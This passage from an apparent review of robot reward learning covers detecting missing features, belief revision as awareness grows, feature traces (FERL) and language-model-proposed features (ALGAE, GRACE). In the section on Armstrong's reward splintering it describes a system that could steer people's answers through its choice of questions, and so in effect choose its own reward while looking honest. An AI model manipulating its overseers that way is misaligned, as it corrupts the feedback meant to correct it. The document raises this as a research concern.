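β can be low even when the list of features is complete, because the robot may have learned one of them incorrectly. Robots often learn their features from data, as functions of the positions of the arm and of every object nearby. If the laptop stood in one place throughout training, the robot may have learned to avoid that place rather than the laptop itself. When the laptop moves, the robot's features can't explain why a person pushes the arm away from it. A robot that asks for a new feature each time this happens will end up with a separate laptop feature for each new position.

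Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to distinguish a missing feature from a moved object. After a push with a low β̂, the robot shifts both the planned and corrected paths by the distance the object has moved, as if the object were still in its old place, and estimates β again for each feature. If a feature explains the shifted push well, that feature belongs to the moved object, and the robot moves the feature along with it. If no feature does, the robot asks the person to teach it a new one.

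In one simulated example, a laptop has moved and a vase has not. Near the laptop's new position, both learned features are zero before and after the person's push, so neither can explain it. When the robot shifts the paths to the laptop's old position, the laptop feature falls from 20.13 on the planned path to 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature stays at zero. The vase feature would have stayed at zero with no push at all, which is very different from what the person did, so β̂ is low for that feature. The smallest push that would produce the change in the laptop feature matches the person's, so β̂ is high for that one.

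This example shows that the method can work, but not how often it makes mistakes. The method also assumes that each push concerns one feature and that the designer has tuned the threshold beforehand. If the robot doesn't know which object moved, it has to try each possibility in turn. Lourenço and colleagues leave open how to recognise a low β that comes from a wrong model of human choice. For example, the method could wrongly report a missing feature when someone steers around the spot where a borrowed laptop used to be.

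### Features that a demonstrator neglected

A person may also pay too little attention to a feature that is on the list and correctly learned. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and let the distance to the laptop vary. Ordinary IRL treats that variation as evidence that the distance matters little. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) instead treats it as a reason to ask a question.

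Their model gives each feature its own β:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + … + βₖwₖφₖ(τ))

Only the product βᵢwᵢ affects the probability of a demonstration, so demonstrations can't distinguish a person who doesn't care about feature i (wᵢ near zero) from one who cares but wasn't paying attention to it (βᵢ near zero).

The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this variance with what simulated demonstrators produce when they do and do not pursue that feature, and uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable set of neglected features. It then tells the person that it is uncertain about those features, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it fits the weights, it assumes that the person was careful about those features in the new demonstrations and about the rest in the original ones.

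In simulations with four relevant features, this method worked better than asking about features at random whenever the original ten demonstrations had neglected just one of them. The benefit depended on which feature was neglected. When it was height above the table, the robot already behaved well, because attending to the other three features also happened to produce low paths.

Merker and colleagues also had 12 people teach a real arm under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. Adding the new demonstrations raised the normalised reward by 0.021 after explanations, but lowered it by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after watching the robot. The gain after explanations depended on a special weighting of the demonstrations. With uniform weighting, these demonstrations also lowered the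 reward, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. An explanation does help justify that weighting, however, because it directs the person's attention to a known feature. Workload did not differ significantly between the conditions, and equal numbers of people preferred watching the robot and receiving the explanation.

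The explanations in this study always named the correct feature, so the study didn't test whether the robot can detect neglect in real people. The method also can't find a feature outside its list of candidates. If the coffee robot has only height on its list, it can't measure the variance in distance from the laptop. If the person takes route B at the same height every morning, the low variance even suggests that they are paying attention to height.

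A longer list of candidate features would help, but it would also lead to more questions about irrelevant ones. In simulations with eight candidates, Merker and colleagues first had the language model GPT-5.2 remove the irrelevant features, using a prompt that told it to reject any whose importance was unclear. This limits the number of questions, but a person with an unusual reason to keep the cup away from the fruit bowl would never get to explain it.

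### False alarms and silent gaps

How often careless choices trigger a false alarm depends on the alarm's threshold and the amount of data. Suppose the coffee robot's alarm has a threshold of ε = 3, and the laptop has a 50% chance of being on its tall stand each morning. After ten mornings, the alarm sounds if the person has chosen the high and low routes at least three times each, which detects the missing laptop feature 89% of the time. For a different person who cares only about height, the list is complete, and the false alarm rate is 1% if they choose consistently (β = 10) and 74% if they choose erratically (β = 2).

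After 100 mornings, the designer has enough data to lower ε to 1. The alarm then catches the missing feature 87% of the time and raises a false alarm for the erratic person only about 7% of the time. But someone who chooses at random will always look like someone whose reasons are missing from the list. The designer can tell them apart by trying the right extra feature, which would predict the choices of the person who has reasons but not those of the person choosing at random.

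A longer list creates the opposite problem, because a listed feature may fit by accident. If the robot also has a feature for route length, and the way around the laptop is always longer, a preference for long routes explains all ten of the mixed mornings. β then grows without limit, and the robot doesn't detect that a feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limitation that only more, and more varied, input can solve. Adding ten mornings with the laptop put away would be enough here. The person would take the short route each time, and if those routes were also higher on five mornings and lower on five, the best β would return to zero.

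All these methods need someone to push the robot, give it an order or demonstrate. In the model behind β̂, a person weighs a better path against the effort of pushing. If the effort of a push counts as 1 unit and each trip over the laptop has an expected loss of 0.5, the person will not push. One push would not prevent later trips either, because the robot has no laptop feature and so cannot learn to avoid the laptop. After 100 mornings, the expected losses total 50, and the robot has received no corrections from which to estimate β.

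## Changing beliefs when a new possibility comes to light

After ten mornings at the desk, the coffee robot is 95% sure that the person likes the arm high. Then someone mentions the laptop, and an engineer adds a feature for whether the cup passes over it. The robot can now consider a third hypothesis, that the person loses 3 units of reward whenever the cup passes over the laptop and doesn't care about height. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how probable this hypothesis is, because the rule only redistributes probability among hypotheses the robot already has. The same problem arises whether the new hypothesis comes from the person, an engineer or a language model.

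### Unlikely, ruled out or unthought of

A learner can recover from giving the truth a very low probability. Under the laptop hypothesis, the person takes route B, around the laptop, 95% of the time, compared with 57% under w = +1. Suppose the robot had initially given the laptop hypothesis a probability of one in a million. Each choice of B would have multiplied that hypothesis's odds relative to w = +1 by 1.66, and it would have become the most probable hypothesis after 26 mornings.

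An unaware robot lacks the laptop hypothesis altogether, so it can't raise the hypothesis's probability, plan for it or ask about it. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that grows barley and has learned over several harvests which seeds and fertiliser work best. One year, many of the crops are deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in high temperatures and that fungicide protects against it. The agent had no variable for fungus and no action for applying fungicide, and it would probably not have discovered either by planting more barley.

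A learner can also know about something and wrongly rule it out. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) developed a theory of how beliefs change as awareness grows. They distinguish discovering something new from finding that a supposedly impossible connection exists. When Columbus planned his route to India, he could not have listed a new continent among the possible outcomes. French doctors in Panama knew about standing water and yellow fever, but had no idea that the two were connected. They stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried the disease bred in the bowls.

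A robot is in the doctors' position if it has a laptop feature but its designer has fixed the feature's weight at zero. Bayes' rule can't correct that weight either.

### None of the above

One way to prepare for new hypotheses is to reserve some probability for what philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis, which is true exactly when every hypothesis on the list is false. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, trace this approach to the philosopher Abner Shimony, who proposed it in 1970 as a way to represent an open mind.

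To update its belief in a hypothesis, a learner needs the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The catch-all hypothesis has no definite likelihood. It covers someone who avoids the laptop and takes route B nearly every time, but also someone in a hurry who nearly always takes the quicker route A. Its likelihood would be an average over everyone it covers, and the robot can't weight that average without first listing them.

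This uncertainty affects all the other probabilities too. Suppose the robot gives the catch-all 20% at the start and splits the rest evenly between w = +1 and w = −1. After ten choices of B, the probability of w = +1 could be anywhere from 0.8% to 95%, depending on the catch-all's likelihood. Only the ratio between the listed hypotheses is unaffected, with w = +1 still 20 times as probable as w = −1.

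Shimony also advised against giving the catch-all a numerical prior, and Wenmackers and Romeijn agree. They accept that the learner's conclusions then depend on the supposition that one of its listed hypotheses is true. The robot can conclude that the person probably likes the arm high under that supposition, but it can't calculate how likely the supposition is. A designer who needs numbers can use a residual, an explicit term for the unlisted part of the reward, as a working substitute for the catch-all.

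When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, its probability comes out of the catch-all. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off" and worried that later theories would have to start with less and less probability. If the catch-all began at 20% and each new theory took half of what remained, the tenth would start with only about 0.02%. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by never giving the catch-all a definite value, so there is no fixed amount to use up. Some philosophers see less need to change standard Bayesianism. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that the case against catch-all hypotheses fails, and that becoming aware of more means becoming able to draw finer distinctions.

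### Keeping the old ratios

Reverse Bayesianism is a rule for the hypotheses that were already on the list. If A and B are two of them, P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it, then

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

The new hypothesis's probability comes from the old ones, in proportion to what each had. If the robot gives the laptop hypothesis 20%, the probability of w = +1 falls from 95% to 76% and that of w = −1 from 5% to 4%, so the odds between them stay at 19 to 1.

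Karni and Vierø derive the rule from the choices a consistent person would make. In the robot's case, suppose one bet pays 1 if w = +1 and another pays 20 if w = −1. At odds of 20 to 1, the bets are equally attractive. The discovery adds a case in which neither pays anything. Under one of their axioms, a discovery should not change the preference between two options that have the same result in every new case. The bets therefore remain equally attractive, so the odds must still be 20 to 1.

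The rule doesn't determine the 20%. Karni and Vierø admit that their theory doesn't predict the probability of new events, but point out that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't determine its starting probabilities either. In later work (2016), they model people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine and attach a probability and a value to such discoveries.

A discovery can also eliminate old hypotheses, a case that Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) added to the theory. For example, the person might mention the laptop and say that they have never cared about the height of the arm. The probabilities of both of the robot's original hypotheses would then drop to zero, so there would be no ratio between them to preserve.

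### Scoring the old evidence again

If the robot only keeps the old ratios, the laptop hypothesis stays at 20% until new data arrive. But the robot has already watched the person go around the laptop ten times, and the laptop hypothesis explains those detours far better than its rivals. The philosopher Clark Glymour identified this problem of old evidence in 1980. Scientists often count well-known facts in favour of a new theory, but under Bayes' rule, conditioning on a fact that is already known leaves every probability unchanged.

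Wenmackers and Romeijn give the example of a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes that a clean kitchen infects 1% of dishes and an unclean one 20%. All five tests are positive. This result has a probability of one in ten billion if the kitchen is clean and about one in 3,000 if it is unclean, so she becomes almost certain that it is unclean. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. The five results already support this new explanation, so she doesn't order more dishes. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as an unclean kitchen.

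Her reasoning requires two steps that Bayes' rule doesn't include. She gives the new hypothesis the prior she would have given it before the tests, and then calculates how well it predicts the results she already has. The coffee robot can do the same. Suppose it gives the laptop hypothesis a prior of 20% and each of the other two 40%, then scores the ten old choices again:

| Hypothesis | Probability of the ten choices | Result if the robot only keeps the old ratios | Result if it scores the old choices again |
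|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the arm high (w = +1) | 0.39% | 76% | 1.3% |
| Likes the arm low (w = −1) | 0.02% | 4% | 0.06% |
| Avoids the laptop | 62% | 20% | 98.7% |

The ratio between the old hypotheses stays at 20 to 1 in both cases. If the robot did not score the old choices again, it would need to see the person take route B on twelve more mornings to become 99% sure about the laptop.

The difference doesn't always change what the robot does. If the laptop is on its tall stand, the route over it is 0.2 higher than the route around it. With the laptop hypothesis at 20%, the expected loss from passing over the laptop is 0.6, while the extra height is worth only about 0.14, so the robot already goes around. But with a prior of 1%, scoring the old choices changes the route. The hypothesis stays at 1% and the robot goes over the laptop if it only keeps the old ratios, whereas scoring the ten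 choices again raises the hypothesis to 75% and the robot goes around.

Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a "silent" and a "vocal" way to handle the catch-all. A silent learner leaves it out and reasons as if the truth were on the list. When a new hypothesis appears, the learner can give it any current probability, so the old evidence may have no effect. A vocal learner includes the catch-all in its formulas, with symbols for the unknown values. It can then assign the new hypothesis a prior in retrospect and update that prior on the old evidence. They recommend staying silent in ordinary use and becoming vocal whenever the list changes.

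Scoring old evidence also requires suitable records. If the robot stored only the height of each route, it can't tell which routes passed over the laptop. Keeping the raw recordings is safer, because a new hypothesis may also change how to interpret them. The inspector first recorded five infected dishes, but once she suspects the test strips, she can be sure only that five tests were positive.

Giving new hypotheses credit for old evidence is risky, because someone can design a hypothesis to fit that evidence. Suppose that after the tenth morning someone proposes that the person goes around the laptop on the first ten mornings and over it from then on. This fits every past choice perfectly, so with equal priors it beats the laptop hypothesis by 1.6 to 1. It is refuted the next morning, when the person goes around the laptop again, but someone can replace it with a version that switches after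 eleven mornings. If this continued, the robot would always expect the person to change routes the next day, and the version proposed after 100 mornings would beat the laptop hypothesis by 129 to 1.

*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses the classical guarantee that a Bayesian learner's predictions eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis. The paper offers a "forward-looking" version that restores a form of this guarantee. This version treats a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the learner did. In the coffee example, this leaves the laptop hypothesis at 20%.

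A designer can also limit the danger by giving very small priors to hypotheses that were built to fit the data. The laptop hypothesis doesn't need a very small prior, because anyone who looked at the desk on the first morning could have proposed it.

### Which ratios to keep

The ratio rule works when the old and new hypotheses can't be true together, but many statements about what a person wants can be. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that reverse Bayesianism is therefore not a general requirement of rationality.

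Steele and Stefánsson describe someone going to the cinema without knowing what is on. This person has considered that the film may be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. Realising that the language may be easy or difficult divides each of these possibilities into finer ones, which they call refinement. Realising that the film may be a drama adds possibilities outside the old list, which they call expansion.

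Suppose a French film and a German film seemed equally likely, but the person knows that any drama at this cinema would be French. If drama now gets a probability of 0.4, the probability of a French film rises to 0.7 and that of a German film falls to 0.3. The ratio between a French thriller and a German thriller needn't change, but the ratio between French and German must, because all of the probability given to drama goes to French. According to *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021), Steele and Stefánsson restrict the rule to pairs of statements whose relative probability the new possibilities don't affect.

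Mahtani argues that no such restriction is enough. In her first example, you hear singing in the shower of a flat where you know of two residents, the landlord and a tenant called Bob. You give each a probability of 0.5, so "a tenant is singing" also has 0.5. Then you realise that there may be another tenant. If "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must keep their one-to-one ratio, the other tenant gets a probability of zero. The restricted rule avoids this by keeping only the ratio between the landlord and Bob. You could then give each of them 0.4 and the other tenant 0.2, which seems reasonable.

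Her second example has the same structure. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that tails always shows a lion. Then you become aware that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The restricted rule keeps heads and the lion equally likely, because neither can occur together with Stonehenge. If you give Stonehenge a probability of 0.1, heads must fall to 0.45, although a fair coin still lands heads half the time. The sensible probabilities are 0.5 for heads, 0.4 for the lion and 0.1 for Stonehenge.

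Mahtani concludes that the right change in belief depends on how a person was already disposed to treat possibilities they had not thought of. In a coin toss, for example, the person would have expected heads half the time whatever the other side showed. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds by dividing the change into two stages. The person first works out how the set of possibilities has changed, then decides how to extend their probabilities to the new set.

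The coffee robot faces this problem as soon as it allows the person to care about both height and the laptop. It then has four hypotheses, because the person may like the arm high or low, and may either lose 3 when the cup passes over the laptop or not mind. If the robot gives the loss a prior of 20% under either height preference and scores the ten old choices again, the two hypotheses without the loss still have odds of 20 to 1 in favor of liking the arm high. But the overall odds that the person likes the arm high fall to 1.4 to 1, because someone who avoids the laptop will nearly always take route B, whatever they think about height.

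When a designer adds a feature, the robot can keep the probability ratios between complete reward functions, but it has to reconsider its beliefs about each weight. If it kept the 20 to 1 odds that the person likes the arm high, it would still make its original mistake despite having the feature that explains it.

### An agent that asks for a missing variable

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) presents an agent that detects when its list of objective features can't be right and asks an expert for help. The agent describes each state by variables, such as whether it is raining, and observes a reward in every state it enters. The reward is an exact function of some of these variables, but the agent initially knows only a few of them.

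In one test, a robot has to buy coffee and bring it to its owner, and it gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. It starts out aware of only one variable, whether the owner has coffee, and one action, moving. Suppose it delivers coffee twice and receives a reward of 1 when it is dry and 0.9 when it is wet. The two final states look the same to the robot, and a reward function can't give one state two different rewards. The robot therefore asks an expert which variable it is missing, and the expert names one that affects the reward.

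Lemma 4 guarantees that after some finite time, the agent's reward function matches the true one in every state it can reach with the actions it knows, and continues to match. Intuitively, this is because every contradiction leads to a new variable, and there are only finitely many variables. The guarantee requires an expert who knows the whole problem, cooperates and never makes a mistake. The true reward must depend only on the current state, without randomness or change over time, and the agent must observe this reward. Innes and Lascarides also assume that an optimal agent would always reach the end of the task.

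An IRL learner sees choices rather than rewards, and noisily rational choices never completely rule out a reward function. The learner therefore has to test whether its candidate reward functions fit those choices poorly, as the alarm based on β does.

The assumption about the expert can also fail in inverse reinforcement learning. A truthful person may not know why they prefer a route, or may be steering around a laptop that someone has borrowed. Even if they name the right feature, the robot still needs a way to measure it.

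Another part of Innes and Lascarides's method transfers to IRL more easily, because it doesn't use observed rewards. The expert sometimes tells the agent that another action would have been better. If the expert prefers one action to another in one state and the reverse in a state that looks identical to the agent, the agent asks which variable differs between the two states. Similarly, if the person takes route B across the desk on Tuesday, when the laptop is there, and route A on Wednesday, when it isn't, the coffee robot could ask what was different about Tuesday. Since people's choices are noisy, it should wait for more than one such pair before asking. If the person takes route B every morning, the robot sees no conflict and doesn't ask.

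Innes and Lascarides's agent has no record of a newly discovered variable's past values, so it can't rescore old evidence. It discards its old counts but keeps the relative probabilities it learned from them. If it scored models without the new variable on all the data and models with it on only the recent data, the comparison would tend to favour the models with less data to explain.

For example, suppose the agent is 90% sure that rain affects whether it gets wet and 10% sure that nothing does. It then discovers umbrellas. With the setting used in the experiments, it moves a tenth of each model's probability to a copy of that model that also includes the umbrella. It now assigns 81% to rain alone, 9% to rain and the umbrella, 1% to the umbrella alone and 9% to neither. The ratio between the two original models is still 9 to 1, as reverse Bayesianism requires. Any further change in the probabilities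 has to come from new experience.

The coffee task has 256 combinations of state and action, and a second task, in which the agent assembles products in a factory, has 774,144. The agent learned near-optimal behaviour in both. It learned faster than a version that discarded everything after each discovery, so the ratios were useful even without the original data. In the coffee task, an expert who tolerated more mistakes never mentioned the action of fetching an umbrella, because the agent already behaved well enough that the expert had no reason to interrupt.

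### When a familiar feature loses its meaning

So far, the old features have kept their meaning as the list grew, but Stuart Armstrong's essay *Reward splintering for AI design* deals with features that stop making sense in new settings. A label such as "happiness" covers many things that usually occur together, including a feeling of well-being, smiling and answering "I am happy" in a survey. Armstrong calls it model splintering when these stop occurring together. If the reward depends on the label, reward splintering occurs as well, and the reward no longer determines what the system should pursue.

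In the essay's example, an AI system talks to people, who then click a button to show whether they are happy or disappointed. Its reward is the click. Later, the system learns to detect smiles and finds that smiles and clicks almost always occur together. The reward could now refer to either, but this matters only when the two favour different behaviour, such as when a smiling person leaves without clicking or a bored one clicks at random. The system's own actions can also separate things that used to go together. For example, a system with the goal of enforcing the law may become powerful enough to change it.

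The essay proposes a way to measure the problem. The system lists simple reward functions that fit its training data, finds the best score it could reach by pursuing each one alone, and averages those scores. It then subtracts the best score it could reach on a mixture of them all. Suppose one policy earns 10 for clicks and 2 for smiles, another earns 2 and 10, and a compromise earns 7 and 7. The system can score 10 on either reward alone but only 7 on an equal mixture, so the difference is 3. If one policy earned 10 for both, the difference would be zero and the ambiguity would be harmless.

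The coffee robot could meet the same problem after it has learned to avoid the laptop. One morning, a waterproof tablet and a paper sketchbook are on the desk. The person may want the robot to avoid electronic devices or things that a spill would ruin. Both explanations predict the ten old choices equally well, so rescoring those choices can't distinguish them. With equal priors, the laptop hypothesis's 98.7% splits into about 49% for each. As with the two designs on the coin, dividing a hypothesis gives the robot no reason to change its other probabilities.

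The essay suggests the system should act conservatively or ask for advice. Here the robot can do both, by keeping the cup away from the tablet and the sketchbook until the person explains. But advice becomes less useful if the system can predict how its questions will affect the answers. The person would probably say yes whether the robot asked about protecting their electronics or about protecting anything a spill would ruin, so the robot could in effect choose its own reward by choosing the question.

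People could label examples of manipulative questions and train the system to avoid similar ones. The essay, which reports no experiments, acknowledges that a sufficiently capable system could still get whichever answer it chose by asking questions that its training would classify as honest. At that point, people would have nothing more to teach it, and it would have to rely on its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution.

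## Adding and editing features in robot reward learning

After being told about the laptop, the coffee robot still needs a laptop feature, which is a function that takes the positions of its arm and the objects on the desk and returns a number, such as how close the cup is to the laptop. Early methods built these functions from simpler ones supplied by the designer. Later, people taught robots new features by moving the robot's arm, and in recent work language models write the features as code. As features became easier to add, researchers found that a robot also has to be able to change and remove them.

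### Building features from given parts

A reward may depend on two facts together. Suppose the laptop is sometimes on the left half of the desk and sometimes on the right, and the person always carries the cup across the other half. A robot with only the features "cup on the left" and "laptop on the left" can't represent this preference as a weighted sum, because the laptop's weight adds the same amount to both routes. It needs the combined feature "cup and laptop both on the left". With a weight of −2 on that feature and +1 on "cup on the left", the reward favours the correct route wherever the laptop is.

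Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) developed an IRL method that finds such combinations automatically. According to *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), it works well when states are discrete, but not when positions vary continuously. The designer also has to supply the components, and the reward has to be expressible as logical combinations of them. An earlier method by Ratliff and colleagues (2007) grows decision trees that separate expert behaviour from other behaviour. It handles larger problems, but also needs a good set of base features and performs badly when the demonstrator is not an expert.

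A combination can require, forbid or ignore each yes-or-no component, so the number of possible combinations triples with each added component and reaches about 3.5 billion with twenty. Choi and Kim (2013) treated the combined features as unknowns and inferred them together with the weights. Their prior is nonparametric, so it sets no upper limit on the number of features.

A prior that favors shorter lists keeps the list from growing without end. Suppose, for simplicity, that each additional feature halves a list's prior probability. On the desk with the moving laptop, the original features predict each choice with a probability of 0.5, and adding the combined feature raises this to 0.73. After ten mornings, the longer list fits the choices about 45 times as well, so it is about 22 times as probable as the shorter one despite the halving. A useless feature doesn't improve the fit, so adding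 it makes the list half as probable.

These methods can discover which combinations matter, but they can't add information that the components lack. The robot gave the combined feature some probability from the start, so that feature was never missing from its hypotheses. If the person steers the cup out of a lamp's glare and no component measures light, no combination will describe what they are doing.

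### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) presents a method, FERL, that lets a person teach a robot a feature it has no parts to build. When a low estimate of β suggests that the robot's list of features can't explain a push, the robot asks for feature traces, which are movements that start where the missing feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person holds the robot's arm above the laptop and leads it away until the distance feels safe.

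From these traces, a small neural network φ learns to give every state a value between 0 and 1. The value should fall along each trace, but people's hands are imprecise, so FERL uses a noisy model of the comparison between two states:

P(s > s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

This is the probability that a person places s before s′ in a trace. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

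L = −Σ log P(s > s′) − ½ Σ (log P(s > s′) + log P(s′ > s))

The first sum runs over all pairs of states in the same trace, where s is the earlier one. These pairs determine only the order within each trace, so the network's values could fall from 0.9 to 0.5 along one trace and from 0.4 to 0 along another. The second sum, over pairs of starting states and pairs of final states from different traces, discourages this because it is smallest when both states in a pair have the same value.

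Just ten traces of 39 states each, the average length in the experiments, produce 7,500 comparisons for training. According to the 2022 paper, the researchers didn't ask people to rate states with numbers because the network would need a very large set of ratings and people are unreliable at quantifying their preferences. A person can still add a rating from 0 to 10 at either end of a trace if the feature is hard to show at full strength.

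The traces also need variety. If they all lead from the laptop towards the window, distance from the window also falls along every trace, and the network may learn that distance instead. FERL works best when the person starts at different heights and moves away from the laptop in different directions.

The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push it couldn't explain. Suppose the push lowered the path's total closeness to the laptop from 5 to 2, and the step size α is 0.2. The usual update gives the new feature a weight of 0.2 × (2 − 5) = −0.6, and the robot plans a new path that stays farther from the laptop.

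FERL updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, so this push leaves the other weights alone, including any mistakes from earlier pushes. A coffee robot that had wrongly learned that the person likes the arm high would still believe this after adding a laptop feature. To correct the mistake, the robot would have to rescore the earlier evidence, as Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend.

### Feature traces against deep IRL

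The obvious alternative is deep IRL, which uses demonstrations to train a neural network on the raw positions. Bobu and colleagues compared the two approaches on a robot arm with seven joints.

The first experiment tested whether FERL could learn individual features from an expert's traces. The six features included distance to the table, the angle of the cup and distance to a laptop. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones across 10,000 test states, many of which were far from any trace. The network learned only the rough shape of the hardest feature, which penalised collisions with two objects and, more mildly, passing between them.

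When the network received both the positions and the orientation of the robot's hand, it learned accidental correlations between them. The researchers therefore trained each feature on positions alone or on orientation alone, so a person had to decide beforehand which kind of input mattered for each one.

The main comparison used three tasks. In each, the true reward gave a weight of 10 to one feature the robot knew, 10 to one it lacked, and 0 to the angle of the cup, which it also knew but should have learned to ignore. The missing feature was distance to the laptop in the first task, distance to the table in the second, and in the third a measure of personal space that extended further in front of a person than to the side.

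Deep IRL received the known features as extra inputs, so it didn't have to relearn them. Its demonstrations also averaged 61 states, compared with 39 for FERL's traces. FERL still learned a reward closer to the true one at every amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). FERL's error fell steadily with more traces, while deep IRL's showed no such trend with more demonstrations. The researchers then used each learned reward to plan paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, and FERL's paths scored better under the true reward (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001).

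They attribute the advantage to what each kind of input contains. A demonstration has to teach the robot both what matters and how to balance it against everything else at the same time. A trace teaches one feature at a time and also covers states that a good demonstration would avoid, such as the space directly above the laptop.

Twelve people new to FERL then taught three of these features in a simulator, because the pandemic kept them from using the real arm. Each gave ten traces per feature. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to those of an untrained network, and did not differ significantly from the experts' (p = 0.0964). A reward built on the users' features also outperformed deep IRL trained on expert demonstrations from the real robot (p < 0.0001), although experts supplied the corrections used to combine the features.

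The participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. It remains open whether people can turn vague dissatisfaction with a robot's behaviour into a good set of traces. Bobu and colleagues also expect abstract features such as comfort to be hard to teach, since a person may recognise them without knowing how to demonstrate them.

FERL doesn't always outperform neural networks either. The 2022 FERL paper extends the method to robots that start with no features and learn them one by one from a person. FERL usually beat deep IRL in that setting, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation. The networks that outperformed FERL in Mehta and Losey's experiments had learned from both corrections and demonstrations, while deep IRL in the FERL study learned only from demonstrations.

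### Asking a language model what is missing

Feature traces cost the person time for every new feature. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, replaced them with a language model's general knowledge. Their method, ALGAE, needs only ordinary demonstrations from the person and repeats four steps:

1. The robot computes the best trajectory under its current reward.
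2. A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, compares this trajectory with the person's demonstration and names one new feature that could explain the difference.
3. The model writes code that calculates the feature from the robot's state.
4. IRL fits the weights of the enlarged list, and the robot checks whether its new best trajectory is close enough to the demonstration. If not, it starts again.

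With height as its only feature, the coffee robot might plan a low route straight over the laptop, while the person's demonstration goes around it. If a language model is given both paths, the positions of the objects and the fact that the arm is carrying coffee, it will probably suggest horizontal distance to the laptop as the missing feature. The paths also differ in many other ways, such as length or curvature, but the model's knowledge of coffee and laptops makes the useful explanation more likely.

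Peng and colleagues tested whether the comparison helps a language model list the right features, or whether a description of the task is enough. They removed one relevant feature at a time, then moved the relevant object to see whether the learned reward still worked. The table gives the results for a simulated arm carrying coffee. The best possible trajectory scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

| Method | Laptop | Table | Cup angle | Person |
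|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Model lists features from the description, IRL fits weights | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Model chooses both features and weights | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| IRL on the raw state | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Random trajectory | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

ALGAE did much better than the alternatives for the laptop but only matched one of them for distance to the person. In simple grid worlds, it scored 1.00 on all three tasks with moved objects. Without a comparison to work from, the language model tended to list many irrelevant features. This was worse on a real walking robot in a cluttered room, where the model included the robot's position relative to every object in view.

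In the simulations, ALGAE decided when to stop by comparing the two trajectories using the true features, including those the robot lacked. A robot in someone's home would have to ask the person whether its behaviour was now right, or rely on an imperfect test such as the estimate of β. The prompt for the arm also hinted at keeping the cup low and upright by mentioning that it was fragile and might slip.

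ALGAE can propose only features it can calculate from the robot's state, and its language model is prompted for features based on visible objects, so it would not suggest that the person wants the robot to work quietly. Peng and colleagues add that ALGAE works only when the language model's priors match what the person wants.

### Rewriting the whole reward

A language model can also write the complete reward as a program, with no separate list of features. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm et al., 2026) maintains a collection of such programs and improves them by a process modelled on evolution. A program does well if it gives high rewards to states from expert demonstrations and low rewards to other states. The language model receives a program and examples it scores wrongly, then rewrites the code. *GRACE* keeps the best programs for the next round.

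GRACE then trains an agent on the best program and adds the agent's behaviour to the examples that should score low. This would reveal the coffee robot's original mistake. A program that rewards height can distinguish the person's demonstrations from low routes over the laptop, but an agent trained on that program lifts the cup as high as it can. Once this behaviour is among the examples that should score low, the program no longer distinguishes them well from the demonstrations.

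On four standard simulated tasks with walking and hopping robots, agents trained on GRACE's rewards scored 77% to 98% as high as agents trained on the true reward. The language model received no description of the environment. Each task took about 2,000 calls to the model, so the approach is better suited to development in a simulator than to a conversation at someone's desk. At a desk, trying out a wrong reward could also ruin a laptop.

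The result is readable code, and each rewrite can add, narrow or delete a rule, whereas FERL and ALGAE only add to the feature list.

### What a growing list costs

A superfluous feature can be harmful, because IRL will give it a weight of zero only if the demonstrations show that the feature doesn't matter.

Suppose the person would lose 3 units of reward whenever the cup passed over the laptop, and a plant stands so close to the laptop that every route over the laptop also passes the plant. If both are on the robot's list of features, the demonstrations determine only the sum of their two weights, and a learner that starts both at zero and updates them equally ends with −1.5 for each. Then someone moves the plant to the other side of the desk. A detour around the laptop would reduce the reward by 2 units because of the extra distance, but the robot expects to lose only 1.5 by passing over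 the laptop, so it carries the coffee over it. If a detour around the plant would reduce the reward by only 1 unit, the robot takes that detour unnecessarily.

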